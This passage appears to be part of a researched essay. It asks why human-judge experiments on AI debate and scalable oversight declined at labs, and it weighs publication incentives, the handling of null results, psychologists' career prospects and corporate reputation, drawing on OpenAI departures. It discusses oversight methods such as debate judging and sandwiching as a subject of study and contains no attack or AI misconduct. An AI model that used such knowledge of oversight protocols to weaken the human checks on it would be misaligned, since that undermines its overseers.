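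The study by Khan and colleagues is the best evidence against the idea that human judges hurt a paper. It won a best paper award at ICML 2024 and earned a talk in a session on alignment. Two of its authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, were fellows of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so work with human judges can bring recognition early in a career. The abstract gives the results for people and models side by side, so the prize does not show that the human trial helped. Michael described the award as a prize for running tests like his own group's "with AIs". On that reading, the new contribution was showing that models could debate, and the choice of judge mattered less.

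NeurIPS reviewers accepted two more studies with human judges in 2025 and 2026. Both also used model judges, and the paper by Carro and colleagues has about 150 model verdicts for every human one. A researcher who wants to publish a human trial can add a model comparison with little extra work, and after 2024 it would be odd not to. Conference rewards may therefore explain why so many papers with human judges now include model judges too, but they don't explain why anyone would leave out the human judges.

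Citation counts do not settle whether studies with human judges or studies with model judges earn more recognition. By September 2026, the paper by Khan and colleagues had 244 citations, or about eight for every month since it appeared. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so a fair comparison would need monthly rates from the same index. Khan and colleagues also used both human and model judges, so their paper can't be counted for either side.

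The larger problem for the publication explanation is that human judges of debate became rarer at the labs while universities and independent groups kept using them, even though lab researchers depend less on conference papers than academics do. At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano do not seem to have been seeking academic credit. They described their experiments in online posts, without the accuracy figures that a conference reviewer would have demanded.

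### The treatment of null results

Null results are hard to publish in many fields, and this could discourage human trials in particular because they so often find no effect. But reviewers have a good reason to be less interested in a null result from a small study, which may have missed a real benefit. Kenton and colleagues also had mostly unexciting results, which Michael called "a little bit disappointing", but their paper still reached the main conference. Their study used five million model calls, so reviewers may care more about scale than about positive results.

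The preference for positive results could instead affect how researchers describe a human trial. When the New York University group announced in 2023 that debate had helped, one online reader remarked that academics have to present every result as positive. Michael replied that he did see the result as positive and would have said in the paper if he didn't. He added that the team had not corrected for the other tests because the comparison with p = 0.04 was its planned main test. That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but the sample was still small. The accusation of spin also fits poorly with the group's record, since it had already published two null results and announced them in the titles.

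The criticism applies more to Carro and colleagues. They wrote that consultancy does not improve accuracy but that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics", although neither change was statistically significant (p = 1.0 for both). Someone who read only the introduction would think the study had found a second benefit.

### What a psychologist would gain

An experimental psychologist considering the 2019 jobs had to think about how the work would count outside AI. Psychology departments judge candidates largely by articles in psychology journals, and many hiring committees would struggle to evaluate an ICML paper. A psychologist who spent 2019 and 2020 on OpenAI's debate experiments would have had two online posts to show for it. Anthropic's sandwiching paper has 46 authors, so a committee could learn little from a name in the middle of the list.

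The subject matter is another obstacle to publication. Psychology journal editors usually want findings about how people think, and a finding that one set of debate rules works better than another mostly interests people who plan to use debate. Such a finding may also be out of date once the models change. Irving and Askell had warned about this gap between engineering and science.

Some of their questions were about people in general, though, and would have interested researchers outside AI, such as whether a person who judges well in one subject also judges well in another, and whether training improves judgment. Tetlock, whose forecasting research was their model, built a distinguished academic career on questions like these. A study that suits neither psychologists nor machine-learning reviewers can also go to a conference on human-computer interaction, where small experiments on people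 are normal.

Taking an oversight job therefore probably hurt the careers of psychologists who planned to return to a psychology department and had little effect on those who planned to stay in industry. This is an inference from how the two fields usually work. No psychologist is on record as having turned down an oversight job for this reason.

### Research that affects a company's image

The evidence about companies comes mainly from OpenAI, and all of it concerns policy and economics. The earliest case is a dispute from 2023, before the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fortune (2024), Altman had berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

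Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. He also said he lacked time for research he considered important. OpenAI disbanded his team, and its economic research group moved under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

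Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, resigned in September 2025. WIRED obtained accounts of his farewell message, which eWeek summarises in *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Cunningham wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said at least one other member of the team had left in recent months. The accusation was that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the economic harm AI might do.

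OpenAI rejected this, saying that the team does rigorous work to help the company, policymakers and the public understand how AI affects the economy, and that it had widened the scope of that work. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also responsible for outcomes, because it was putting the technology into the world. Kwon's argument is fair for a company to make, but it also supports part of Cunningham's point, because a research group whose employer expects it to consider outcomes faces a constraint that a university economist does not.

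The case helps to separate reputation from policy demand, since either motive would put social scientists on the same subjects. A company that wants to know what AI will do to jobs needs the unwelcome findings as much as the welcome ones, whereas one that wants good publicity would rather not release the unwelcome ones. If Cunningham was right, image played some part in how OpenAI handled its economic research. But the evidence is one man's message, reported through unnamed sources and disputed by the company, and it doesn't show why OpenAI had set up an economics team.

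It is even weaker evidence about human judges. Cunningham did not move to oversight experiments when he was free to choose. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he now works there on measuring AI capabilities and modeling how AI systems improve themselves. All three disputes came more than two years after OpenAI's debate experiments ended, so they are poor evidence about what the company wanted in 2020.

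Fear of embarrassing results doesn't seem to be why companies avoided human-judge experiments. Anthropic reported that its participants were often wrong when they were most confident, and Google DeepMind reported that its raters trusted an AI fact-checker too much. Both results are awkward for a company that sells AI systems, but neither caused much controversy. However, outsiders can't tell how many studies the labs decided not to publish.

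Lack of attention is a more plausible influence than fear of embarrassment. Journalists will write about job losses in almost any week, but they are harder to interest in a table of judges' accuracy. Oversight research can still reach the general public. Quanta Magazine, for example, ran a feature on debate that quoted Michael, then at New York University. The idea appealed to general readers because two AI systems would argue with each other. The person who has to choose between them is less newsworthy, although most of the 2019 questions were about that person.

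### What silence can show

No one who moved away from human-judge experiments has publicly given their own or their company's reputation as the reason. Barnes and Christiano pointed to a theoretical limit, and Irving gave other reasons for changing jobs.

Their silence is only weak evidence against this explanation. If image did influence the change of direction at OpenAI, and each of the five people best placed to know (Irving, Askell, Barnes, Christiano and Ouyang) had a 10% chance of saying so in public, all five would stay silent roughly 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Someone who initially thought this explanation 30% likely should therefore lower that only to about 20%. The 10% is a guess, but it is hard to argue for a much higher figure, because researchers who leave a lab often still need its goodwill, and many go on using its models or applying to funds that it supports.

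Concern for reputation could also have shaped hiring without anyone noticing. A manager who expected more credit for an economics team than for a study of debate judges could have advertised for economists, without cancelling an experiment or giving anyone a reason to resign. Brundage and Cunningham complained because they had research they wanted to publish and felt restricted. If a lab had blocked a finished study of human judges, the researchers might well have complained too, so the absence of such complaints is stronger evidence against suppression than against neglect.
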